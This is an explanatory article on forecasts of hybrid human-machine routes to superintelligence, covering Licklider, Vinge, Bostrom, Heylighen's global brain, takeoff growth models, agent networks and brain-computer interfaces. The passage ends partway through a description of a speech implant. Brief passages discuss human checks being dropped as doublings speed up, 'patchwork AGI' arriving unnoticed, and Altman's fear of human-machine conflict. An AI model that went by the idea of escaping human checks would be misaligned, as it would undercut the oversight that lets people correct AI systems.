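# Hybrid human-machine routes to superintelligence in AI forecasting

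## What hybrid routes are and how takeoff is modelled

A hybrid route to superintelligence is a path to superhuman capability in which people remain working parts of the system that reaches it. In the more familiar forecast, people build a machine that reaches that capability alone. Forecasters of hybrid routes expect that people, software and stored data will first work as one system that can do what no person or program could do alone. The idea goes back at least to 1960, and its supporters have never agreed on which connection would produce superhuman capability. Some point to the network that joins people to one another, some to the link between a brain and a computer, and some to AI researchers who use AI to build better AI.

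### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance across almost all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in his short essay *Superintelligence*, defined it as a general intelligence that far outdoes the best human brains in "every significant cognitive domain". A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess but is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else.

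Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), gives a second definition that suits hybrid routes better. As quoted in Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Collective superintelligence*, the book defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". The members need only ordinary intellects, so people qualify. The definition also compares the system with the best existing system of any kind, including organisations, rather than with the best human brain. A large company can already do things that no individual could, but it doesn't meet this definition, and a network of people and machines would have to perform far better than such a company to do so.

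Bostrom lists several ways people have made groups cleverer: scientific journals, peer review, the patent system, norms against personal attacks in argument, better communication tools, and more people. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares such a collective with a "speed superintelligence", a mind that does what a person does, only much faster. The collective is at a disadvantage because it needs tasks that split into parallel parts, and communication between those parts adds overhead. If the task is to find one fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. The post tentatively suggests that a fast single mind could match a comparable collective at anything. That may be right, but nobody can yet run a person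 at ten times normal speed.

Transformative change is change in the economy and in science on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever kind of system causes it, so a forecaster can expect it without expecting superintelligence. To illustrate the scale, Bostrom's 2014 book cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson, who put the characteristic doubling time of the world economy at 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

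### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) distinguished symbiosis, in which a person is a "working part", from two other kinds of system. In what an earlier writer had called the "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends abilities such as reach or sight. In systems that engineers meant to be fully automatic, people remain only to perform the functions nobody managed to automate. Symbiosis lies between the two. Licklider compared it to the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect depends on the tree for food.

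A route counts as hybrid if its superhuman capability would be lost without the people involved. If an office's staff approve whatever the software produces, and the output would be just as good without them, the office is an automated system rather than a hybrid one.

Licklider's evidence for the partnership came from tracking his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching for information, plotting graphs and calculating. On one occasion he wanted to compare six experimental results on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had used the same measure of noise. He needed several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable and a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate, but it suggested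 a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no program covered, while machines would do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions.

He did not expect this to last for ever. Licklider conceded the distant future to machines alone and claimed for the partnership only a "fairly long interim", during which it would produce the main intellectual advances. For the length of the interim he started from an Air Force study group, which had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, and he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. A forecast with that much room in it is hard to refute. Its order of events has lasted better than its numbers, and much of the later argument concerns how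 long the middle stage can be. (Some references date the paper to 1962. The journal issue is that of March 1960, and the memorial reprint *In Memoriam* gives the same date. The engineer Douglas Engelbart did publish his plan for augmenting human intellect in 1962.)

### Vinge's four routes

For Licklider the partnership was a stage on the way to something else. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought it might go all the way. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human, probably between 2005 and 2030, and named four ways it could happen:

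- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as one superhuman entity
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Two routes on this list are hybrid, networks together with their users and close human-machine interfaces. Biological improvement is not, because it needs no machine. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, meaning the use of tools, interfaces and networks to raise what people can do rather than building a separate machine mind. He counted ordinary advances as steps along the way. He regarded any improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on as an increase over natural intelligence, and he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation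 could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence.

Vinge judged amplification "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI because he thought evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in the human brain. Amplification builds on a working mind, whereas building a machine mind requires first finding out what a mind is. He offered two precedents from biology in which something new grew out of something that already existed, and called them conjectural. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to more primitive crystalline growth, and Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which organisms live together to the benefit of both, was a great driving force in evolution.

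The argument has two weaknesses. The first is its premise that a builder of machines must first understand people. Bostrom doubted this. He thought copying the brain was the surer way to machine intelligence, but that a design quite unlike the brain might well arrive sooner. (He also mentions a "hybrid approach", by which he means a mixture of AI designs, not a system of people and machines.) The second weakness appears in Vinge's own discussion of brain implants. He wrote that a fast link into the optic nerve would require knowledge of the fine-scale architecture of vision, and that a fast link that added to the brain's existing paths would be far harder still. Amplification was supposed to avoid the need for such knowledge. His case holds up well for screens, shared databases and networks, which leave the brain as it is, but much less well for the close coupling that would make an individual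 user superhuman.

Bostrom's 2014 book has a similar list but ranks it differently. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (running a scanned brain as software), biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Bostrom thought the interfaces unlikely to yield superintelligence. In the post's diagram, arrows run from networks and organisations to the development of AI and emulation. Better-organised people thus help to build the machine that overtakes them, which is a much smaller role for a hybrid than Vinge had in mind.

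Vinge thought the internet was moving fastest of all the projects he listed and might reach the Singularity before anything else did. He observed that four quantities were rising together: connectivity, bandwidth, archive size and computer speed. Connectivity is how many members of a system can exchange information with one another, and in what pattern. Bandwidth is how many bits pass through a link per second. Archive size is how much information the system can look up, and computer speed is how quickly its machines can process it. Vinge gave no rates and no equation. He also did not ask whether the four could substitute for one another, which matters because more bandwidth does not help people read faster.

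### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Takeoff is the period in which capability goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Most models of takeoff start from a feedback loop. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, argued that a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity also surpasses them in designing machines, so it can design a better one, which can do the same. This reasoning also applies to a team of people and computers that can build a better team of people and computers.

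How fast the loop runs depends on how strongly the output feeds back. Let x be the capability of the system, on a scale where today's level is 1. In exponential growth, the amount added each year is a fixed share of what is already there:

dx/dt = 0.05x

Here x grows at 5 per cent a year, and each doubling takes about 13.9 years, however large x has become. In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself rises with x. The simplest case is

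dx/dt = 0.05x²

Growth here also starts at 5 per cent a year, but it rises to 10 per cent when x reaches 2 and 20 per cent when x reaches 4, because a system twice as capable improves itself twice as fast in percentage terms. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from x = 1 gives x = 1/(1 − 0.05t). The first doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 5 and the one after that 2.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within 20 years, and the formula divides by zero at year 20.

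| Level of x | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 27.7 | 15 |
| 8 | 41.6 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 55.5 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 138.6 | 19.98 |

The last row shows that, on the hyperbolic curve, x passes a thousand times its starting value about a week before year 20. The early years are more useful to a forecaster, and more worrying, because the curves are hard to tell apart. After five years the exponential curve is at 1.28 and the hyperbolic one at 1.33, a difference that could easily go undetected in any real measure of capability.

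The square is only a convenient choice. If growth follows x raised to some power p, the formula diverges only when p is above 1. With p at 1.1 and the same starting rate, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and the formula diverges after 200 years. With p exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 each doubling takes longer than the last. Two forecasters can therefore agree that AI feeds back into its own development and still expect very different outcomes. Loose wording adds to the confusion. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but his account of successors arriving on ever shorter time scales describes hyperbolic growth.

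Economic history is sometimes cited as evidence of hyperbolic growth. Bostrom, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, wrote that humanity once needed about a million years to add enough productive capacity for another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it needed two centuries, and the modern economy adds as much every ninety minutes. These figures do not establish hyperbolic growth, because the time needed to add a fixed amount also shrinks under exponential growth as the economy gets bigger. Hanson's figures are better evidence because they are doubling times, which would stay constant under exponential growth but fell. However, they fell in two large steps, with a characteristic growth rate for each kind of society, and two steps do not establish a smooth curve.

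No real system follows the hyperbolic formula to the end, because no physical quantity becomes infinite. The formula holds only if everything the system needs keeps pace with x. Eventually something does not, such as the electricity supply, the speed of experiments, or the hours people have to read and decide. Suppose each doubling requires a step, such as building a factory, that cannot take less than a year. The example above is unchanged until year 18.75, when x is 16 and the next doubling would have taken under eight months. From then on every doubling takes a full year, so growth is only exponential, and x is about 38 at year 20.

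A bottleneck is a step that cannot be sped up or replaced, and that therefore limits the whole process. It does not by itself make change slow, since a rise to thirty-eight times the starting level would still astonish anyone who lived through it. Whether change is slow depends on when the bottleneck starts to limit progress. Vinge sketched a case in which this happens early. If nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work behind new hardware, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

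### What the forecasts disagree about

Forecasters who consider hybrid routes disagree first about what connecting more people adds. The number of possible links in a group rises much faster than its membership, from 45 pairs among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Those links could bring more useful exchanges or just more messages that nobody answers. PhilGoetz, a commenter under *Superintelligence 5*, took the more pessimistic view. He claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as he guessed the number of scientists had risen, because a scientific community can absorb only so much. Another reader answered that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. PhilGoetz had not put his data online, so his figures can't settle the matter. Better tools for sorting and sharing information should put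 a great deal of wasted ability to use if attention is the limit, but connecting more people will help much less if the remaining problems are just harder.

Forecasters also disagree about how much human bandwidth limits the partnership between people and machines. Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", but in the same sentence credited their nervous systems with very many channels working in parallel. In other words, a person takes in and gives out little information but does a great deal of processing in between. Forecasters who think low bandwidth holds the partnership back want to increase it. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second straight from the brain would be of great use to stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. The opposing view is that bandwidth matters little as long as people send only short,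 valuable messages, such as a goal or a correction.

The last disagreement is over how long people remain useful, which decides whether a hybrid route leads to a distinct outcome. Licklider gave people the job of setting goals "at least in the early years", and did not say what they would do afterwards. Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, to find out whether a person could still add something to a program that already beat almost everyone. In the growth model, the question becomes more pressing over time because doublings get shorter. A week spent waiting for a person to check a result hardly matters when a doubling takes ten years, but it is about a quarter of a doubling that takes a month, so whoever runs the system then has a strong reason to stop asking people to check.

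## The view that a network of people and machines becomes the superintelligence

Vinge thought that a large network might "wake up" together with its users, but he did not explain how. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has worked on an explanation since the 1990s. He calls the result the global brain, which *Conceptions of a Global Brain* defines as the intelligent network that the world's people form together with the knowledge and communication technologies that connect them. Nobody controls it, and its knowledge is spread over all its parts.

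*Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that an AI improving itself in isolation cannot become superhuman, because intelligence depends on a rich exchange with the outside world through senses and movement. It concludes that only a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies can do so. The argument is a good one against isolation, but it gives weaker support for including people, because cameras, robots and laboratory instruments also put a machine in touch with the world. The case for including people has to rest on what they do inside the network.

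### Traces, links and friction

Heylighen's main mechanism is stigmergy, coordination through traces that the members of a group leave in a shared medium. For example, an animal that crosses a field flattens the tall grass, which makes the crossing easier for the next animal. Each animal that follows flattens the grass further, until there is a path. The animals don't intend to cooperate or need to know that the others exist.

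Heylighen's 2007 book chapter *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* distinguishes two forms of stigmergy. Quantitative stigmergy ranks options that already exist. Ants, for example, lay scent on trails that led them to food, so the most successful trails attract the most ants. Qualitative stigmergy adds something new that prompts further work, as when one wasp adds cells to a nest and another builds on them. His human example is Wikipedia, where a typical article had passed through a few dozen editors, most of whom had never exchanged a message. The text improved because each editor reacted to what the last had left.

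Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed rules that would make the web learn as an ant colony does. If many readers go from page A to page B, the link from A to B grows stronger. If many go on from B to C, the system adds a direct link from A to C. Links that nobody uses fade. Heylighen took the name "global brain" seriously because connections between brain cells also strengthen with successful use. Nobody had applied the rules to the whole web when he wrote, but he saw something close to them in PageRank, Google's method of ranking a page by the links that lead to it.

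A weakness of this kind of learning is that it rewards use regardless of the reason for it. Animals keep to a path because it leads to water, but a link can attract clicks by being shocking or flattering. *Return to Eden* (Heylighen, 2013) lists dangers on the way to a global brain, including "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality.

The mechanism speeds up innovation by lowering friction, Heylighen's word for whatever wastes effort between a cause and its effect. One shot may set a dozen hard billiard balls moving, but balls of soft clay would stop almost at once. Similarly, a story loses details each time somebody retells it, while a forwarded email arrives intact. With less friction, an invention reaches more of the people who could improve it. Some of them improve the medium itself, for example by building a faster network or a better search engine, which lowers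 friction further.

To show how far friction has fallen, Heylighen estimated that a letter on horseback carried information at about 0.03 bits per second, a telegraph at 3 and a modern optical cable at billions, an increase of some 100 billion times in 200 years. His starting point exaggerates the increase because it assumes the courier carried only one letter. A courier with a hundred letters would have matched the telegraph. People also read no faster than before, so his standard letter of 10,000 bytes, or roughly 1,700 words, still takes about seven minutes to read.

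Heylighen acknowledged that the internet's efficiency was still mostly physical and informational, and that a discovery posted online was more likely to be buried under irrelevant material than to change the world. He also concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism, meaning a society so well integrated that it functions as a single organism. His reason was free riders, who benefit from a group's work and give nothing back.

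He had two answers to free riding. Sharing something online takes its author almost no extra effort and may bring a better reputation or useful corrections, so there is little to gain by holding back. Closely connected groups also press their majority's beliefs and rules on the minority, which brings free riders into line. The first answer is convincing for encyclopedias and free software. The second could harm a global brain, because the same pressure also acts on a scientist who is right when everyone else is wrong.

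### The growth model

Heylighen gives no equation for the intelligence of a network. The two equations in his 2007 chapter come from Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, who wanted to explain the growth of the world's population:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here N is the number of people, T is the productivity of their technology, and a, b and c are constants. In the first equation, the population grows towards a limit of bT, the number of people the technology can support. In the second, technology grows faster when there is more of it to build on and more people to have ideas.

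If the population stays at a fixed share of its limit, N is proportional to T, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = kT², where k is another constant. N and T then grow hyperbolically and become infinite at a finite date.

Korotayev and colleagues reported that their curve explained over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962. It stopped fitting after that because people began to have smaller families. Heylighen proposed replacing the number of people with their "human potential", meaning their health, education and general ability to innovate, which can keep rising when the population does not. That is plausible, but he admitted that human potential is hard to quantify and offered no measure of it, so nobody can fit the new version to data, and the 99 per cent figure applies only to the old one.

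The equations also lack any term for connectivity. They use one T for the whole world, so every invention is available to everyone at once. The model therefore assumes, from 500 BC onwards, the condition that a global brain is supposed to bring about.

The date of about 2040 does not come from solving the equations either. Heylighen collected four estimates by other people:

| Who made the estimate | What they extrapolated | Date of the singularity |
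|---|---|---|
| Vinge | machine intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Heinz von Foerster and colleagues | world population | 2026 |
| Ray Kurzweil | technological trends | 2045 |
| Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette | population, economic and financial data | 2052, give or take 10 years |

He summarised them as around 2040, "give or take a decade or two", and said he did not want to put much emphasis on the number. None of the four measured how intelligent a network of people and machines was, so even close agreement among them would be weak evidence for a global brain.

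### The argument from earlier leaps

Three researchers in a Google team argue for this view without relying on a growth curve. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) claims that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it outside people's heads. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system he worked in could do more than he could.

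Large language models learn from the written record of all this, so the essay treats them as the next step in the same sequence. It forecasts a society of eight billion people and hundreds of billions, eventually trillions, of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no further prompting. People and agents would combine in changing teams. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single AI with many other people in the afternoon. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and merge the results.

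This is the most persuasive form of the view because it explains why a clever person without language, books or colleagues would achieve very little, which the picture of a lone machine leaves out. The history is good evidence that organisation matters. But the earlier groups consisted of people because nothing else was available, so we cannot tell from it whether an organisation made entirely of machines would do worse. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds to be non-biological. They insist that people stay in the loop, but mainly for the political reason that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. One can agree with that and still expect the system to work just as well without people.

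### The societies-of-thought study

The essay's main experimental support is a study that Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write, so it is not independent confirmation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning models, which produce long written working before they answer, do better than ordinary chatbots. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and similar subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models. They then used another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count signs of conversation in the working: questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, clashes between viewpoints and attempts to reconcile them.

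The reasoning models' text read much more like a discussion. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to include questions and answers in its reasoning and about 21 points more likely to include a change of viewpoint, after adjusting for length. On one organic chemistry problem, R1's reasoning contained many objections to its own earlier steps, while V3's reached a wrong answer without any.

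Kim and colleagues also tested whether the difference in style affects accuracy. In a smaller model derived from R1, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. One of the 32,768 features was active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realisation. They then tested the model on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Turning the surprise feature up raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while turning it down lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

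That is a large effect from one adjustment, but conversation itself may not be the cause. Turning up randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than turning up random features of other kinds. The surprise feature also led the model to check its results more often, which a person working alone can do too, so the gain may simply come from checking. In the researchers' statistical breakdown, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain, which is evidence against this simpler explanation but doesn't rule it out.

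They also trained small models on the puzzles, rewarding correct answers and correct layout but not dialogue. One model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent over 250 training steps, while questions and clashes of viewpoint became more common. Models that first practised on written dialogues learned faster than models that first practised on monologues with the same correct answers, scoring 38 per cent against 28 per cent at step 40. In a second family of models, the scores were 40 and 18 per cent at step 150. In the first family, a model with no such practice eventually caught up, so the dialogues sped up learning there without raising the final level.

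The strength of the evidence for a "society" depends partly on the AI judge's accuracy. The judge estimated the number of speakers well in 1,196 human debates from which the researchers had removed the names. However, its estimates for a model's reasoning can't be checked in the same way, because there is no list of real participants. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion.

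Evans and colleagues are less cautious, and write that the conversational structure "causally accounts" for the models' advantage on hard problems. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the interventions used small models, mostly on one arithmetic puzzle, and the analysis of the large models is correlational. Even if the finding is right, it would weaken the case for hybrid routes. If a single model can generate a useful argument by itself, a network has less need of separate people to supply one.

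### Whether the network needs its people

Thomas Malone, who founded the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, asks how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before. His wording makes people essential, but he is posing a research question rather than making a forecast, and one possible answer is that people should gradually do less.

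The economist Glen Weyl considers people essential for a different reason. Evans and colleagues take their "plurality model" from *Plurality* (2024), which he wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and a community of contributors. Weyl wants technology that helps people who differ work together, so without people it would have no purpose. Plurality is therefore more an aim for society than a theory of where capability comes from, and a plural society could be an excellent place to live but less capable than a machine.

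In Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people are becoming nodes in a global brain. Her argument runs in four steps:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent".
2. One or more such systems spread across the internet and integrate with leading apps and search engines.
3. People connect to the system in a way that lets them both give it feedback and receive it.
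4. People who do so are part of a global brain.

A phone is enough for the third step. Schneider thinks the first and third steps have already happened and the second probably will within five to ten years. Her conclusion is easier to reach than it sounds, because "hyperintelligent" includes what she calls savant systems, which outdo people at some things and fail at others. She counts today's chatbots among them. A person can also be part of a system without being necessary to it. For example, a driver whose phone reports a traffic jam is a node in Schneider's sense, but the map would hardly change without that driver.

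People matter still less in Comprehensive AI Services, a 2019 model by the engineer Eric Drexler. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the view that superintelligent capability is more likely to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. People may decide what to ask the services for, but they are incidental to the capability.

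Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop a similar idea under the name "patchwork AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people can routinely do, a lower bar than superintelligence. They suggest that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds the news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. The reason to expect such networks is that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs and cheap specialists are good enough. AGI could arrive suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work, and it might go unnoticed for a while.

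People can take part by doing what the agents can't, such as manual work. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this arguably trivialises the idea, because a system that includes a person can rely on that person's general intelligence. They still accept it as patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work while people do narrow jobs. This reverses the roles in Licklider's proposal, in which people set the goals and machines did the clerical work. It also gives people the jobs in which they are easiest to replace.

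### Whether a city or a firm already qualifies

Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city", and Tomašev and colleagues compare groups of agents to corporations. If cities and corporations are already superintelligent, then it is true that networks of people and machines can be superintelligent, but this doesn't predict anything new.

Whether a network counts as a superintelligence depends on what it is compared with. No individual could design an airliner, and the world's scientists together outdo any one of them in almost every field. If the standard is the best single person, the scientific community has been a superintelligence for a long time. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence avoids this result because it requires a system to outperform existing organisations.

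A city is far from being a superintelligence. Its millions of inhabitants know far more than any expert, but it has no way to apply that knowledge to one problem. A mathematician stuck on a proof may never learn that someone two streets away could fix it. A firm is better at this because its managers can assign problems to people, but it does so in only a few lines of business. If a problem does not divide into parts, the firm will probably do about as well on it as its best small team. Wikipedia had over three million articles in English by 2010, far more than any person could write, but Heylighen still considered it a long way from an active, autonomous global brain. These collectives lack a quick way to find the right member and combine that person's knowledge with everyone else's. Supporters of the view think software can now provide one.

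### What would show the view to be false

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sign of a patchwork AGI would be a network that routinely solves problems none of its members could solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. This test is too generous for superintelligence, because ordinary groups of people also do things that none of their members could do alone, such as carrying heavy furniture upstairs.

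A stricter test would give the network a wide range of new problems and a fixed amount of time and money, then give the same problems and budget to its strongest single member, to the best existing organisation and to the same network without its people. The network would have added nothing if its strongest member did as well alone, and it would not be a hybrid if it did as well without people. Researchers can make these comparisons before superintelligence exists, and some already do so on a small scale in experiments on human groups and agent teams.

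Heylighen's 2012 claim that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a distributed network is easier to refute. A single AI system, with no people in it, that far exceeded the best human performance across almost all intellectual work would prove him wrong. The same result might not refute the wider view, because Evans and colleagues see a society inside every reasoning model and regard its training text as stored social intelligence, so they could describe any successful machine as a society. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say beforehand what counts as a separate member. One reasonable rule is that a member must hold information or skills that the others lack and can get only through messages.

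### Connectivity and bandwidth

Every version of the view assumes that many members can reach one another. Stigmergy makes this possible with few links. A hundred people who all write to the same website need only one link each, rather than a link between every pair. It also works at low bandwidth, because a trace stays in the medium until somebody has time to read it. Sorting the traces is difficult, since each person can read only a tiny fraction of them. Heylighen hoped that the medium would learn to sort them. He did not think that extra links were always good, and in *Return to Eden* he warned of failures that spread from one part of a very highly connected system to the next.

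The argument for networks of agents rests on a stronger assumption. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth, and that one coordinator could in principle deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. They suggest that collective intelligence may therefore rise with the number of agents and the density of their interactions, given enough computing power.

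People gain much less from this, because they still read and speak at the old speed. A trillion agents among eight billion people would be 125 agents per person. If each agent needed one minute of its person's attention a day, that person would spend just over two hours a day on them, and at ten minutes each, nearly 21 hours. People can remain working parts of a network that size only if the agents seldom consult them, or if people can take in and give out information much faster than they do now.

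## The view that direct links between brains and computers will do it

People could direct far more agents if they could exchange information with them faster. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, or writes them to it, without using the muscles or senses. So far, surgeons have implanted the fastest BCIs in people with paralysis, who use them to speak, type or move a cursor. Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman expect later versions to connect healthy people's minds to AI, though they want this for different reasons.

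### Three arguments for merging

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, wants to extend the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. His book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) describes it as a hierarchy. Its lower levels recognise simple things, such as the edge of an object, and its upper levels recognise abstract ones, such as irony. He argues that when our ancestors' neocortex expanded, the extra levels made language, art and science possible, but the skull limited how far it could expand. He expects microscopic robots in the 2030s to connect the upper levels to artificial neocortex on remote computers, so that the skull no longer limits expansion.

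The comparison with evolution makes this step sound smaller than it is. New brain tissue grows already wired into the old. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain, while an implant that now lets a paralysed man speak through a computer has 256 electrodes. It is also unclear how long the person would matter. If the artificial part starts equal to the biological part and doubles every year, and the brain doesn't change, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years. The brain could still be essential, but Kurzweil needs to explain why it would be.

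Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, argued at a conference in Dubai in 2017 that phones and computers already give everyone a digital extension, but that the connection to it is too slow, especially for output. A person can take in a screen at a glance but has to type a reply one letter at a time. In a post of 30 October 2026, which El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reproduces, he predicted that output bandwidth "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years".

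Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cares more about avoiding a conflict between humans and machines. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argued that the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He thought that two species would fight if both wanted to be dominant and only one could be, so he preferred that humans and machines form one team. The alternative he saw was for people to act as a "biological bootloader", named after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.

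His argument hardly depends on bandwidth, since he wrote that the merge could take the form of electrodes in the brain or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He argues that a merge would be desirable, but doesn't show that a merged system would be more capable than a machine alone. A friendship with a chatbot would also not obviously prevent the person and the chatbot from having different goals.

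Altman also expected the merge to come sooner than most people thought. He argued that computing hardware and the number of clever people working on AI were both growing exponentially, and that together they produced a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. But multiplying two exponentials gives only a steeper exponential, whose doubling time is constant. If hardware doubles every two years and the workforce every four, their product doubles every 16 months. Shrinking doubling times need feedback, and he does describe some, in which AI works out how to build better chips, which then run better AI. That feedback doesn't involve brain implants, so it supports a forecast of rapid progress in AI better than a forecast of a merge.

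### How much information people give out

Musk's argument depends on how fast people can output information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) measured this for speech in 17 languages by multiplying the number of syllables per second by the average information in each syllable. A syllable carries more information the harder it is to predict from the one before. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable talk more slowly, and the average rate across the languages was about 39 bits per second.

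At 39 bits per second, a person talking day and night would need about 297 days to convey one gigabit (a billion bits, or 125 megabytes). A computer link that carries 10 gigabits per second would take a tenth of a second, which is about 256 million times faster. This is the kind of gap Musk has in mind, but it matters only if the person has a gigabit to send.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) give a reason to doubt that people do. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* they surveyed many kinds of human behaviour and found rates of around 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on BCI bandwidth, explains that these rates measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove per second. A very fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character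 carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

The same calculation gives conversation, at 160 words a minute, a rate of about 13 bits per second rather than 39. Both figures can be right, because Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, and a listener who uses the whole sentence is surprised less often. The number of bits in speech therefore depends partly on the listener, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

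Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so the survey also included tasks that depend mainly on perception or memory. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who studied a cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second, which is close to the typist's rate.

An obvious objection is that the result depends on what the experimenter counts. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out, pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to a typist's rate, but it would matter a great deal to a pianist. The measure also leaves out what the brain does alongside the task, such as keeping the typist upright and correcting the path of each finger. These are good reasons not to call 10 bits per second the speed of the brain, but they help Musk's case less, because a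 person who directs an AI is choosing what to ask for, and the measure does count choices. He can more plausibly answer that the survey covered only existing channels, so it could not include a link that reads an intention before the brain has turned it into words or movements.

### How an implant turns neural activity into words

Existing implants don't read intentions at that stage. The clearest account of how they work comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, who followed a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He was paralysed, and his speech was severely impaired. The system turns his attempts to speak into text as follows:

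1. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to say something, the electrodes pick up the firing of individual neurons and the electrical fields around them.
2. A computer cuts the signals into short slices of time and reduces each slice to a set of numbers.
3. Every 80 milliseconds a neural network turns the numbers into a probability for each phoneme, one of the basic sounds of English.
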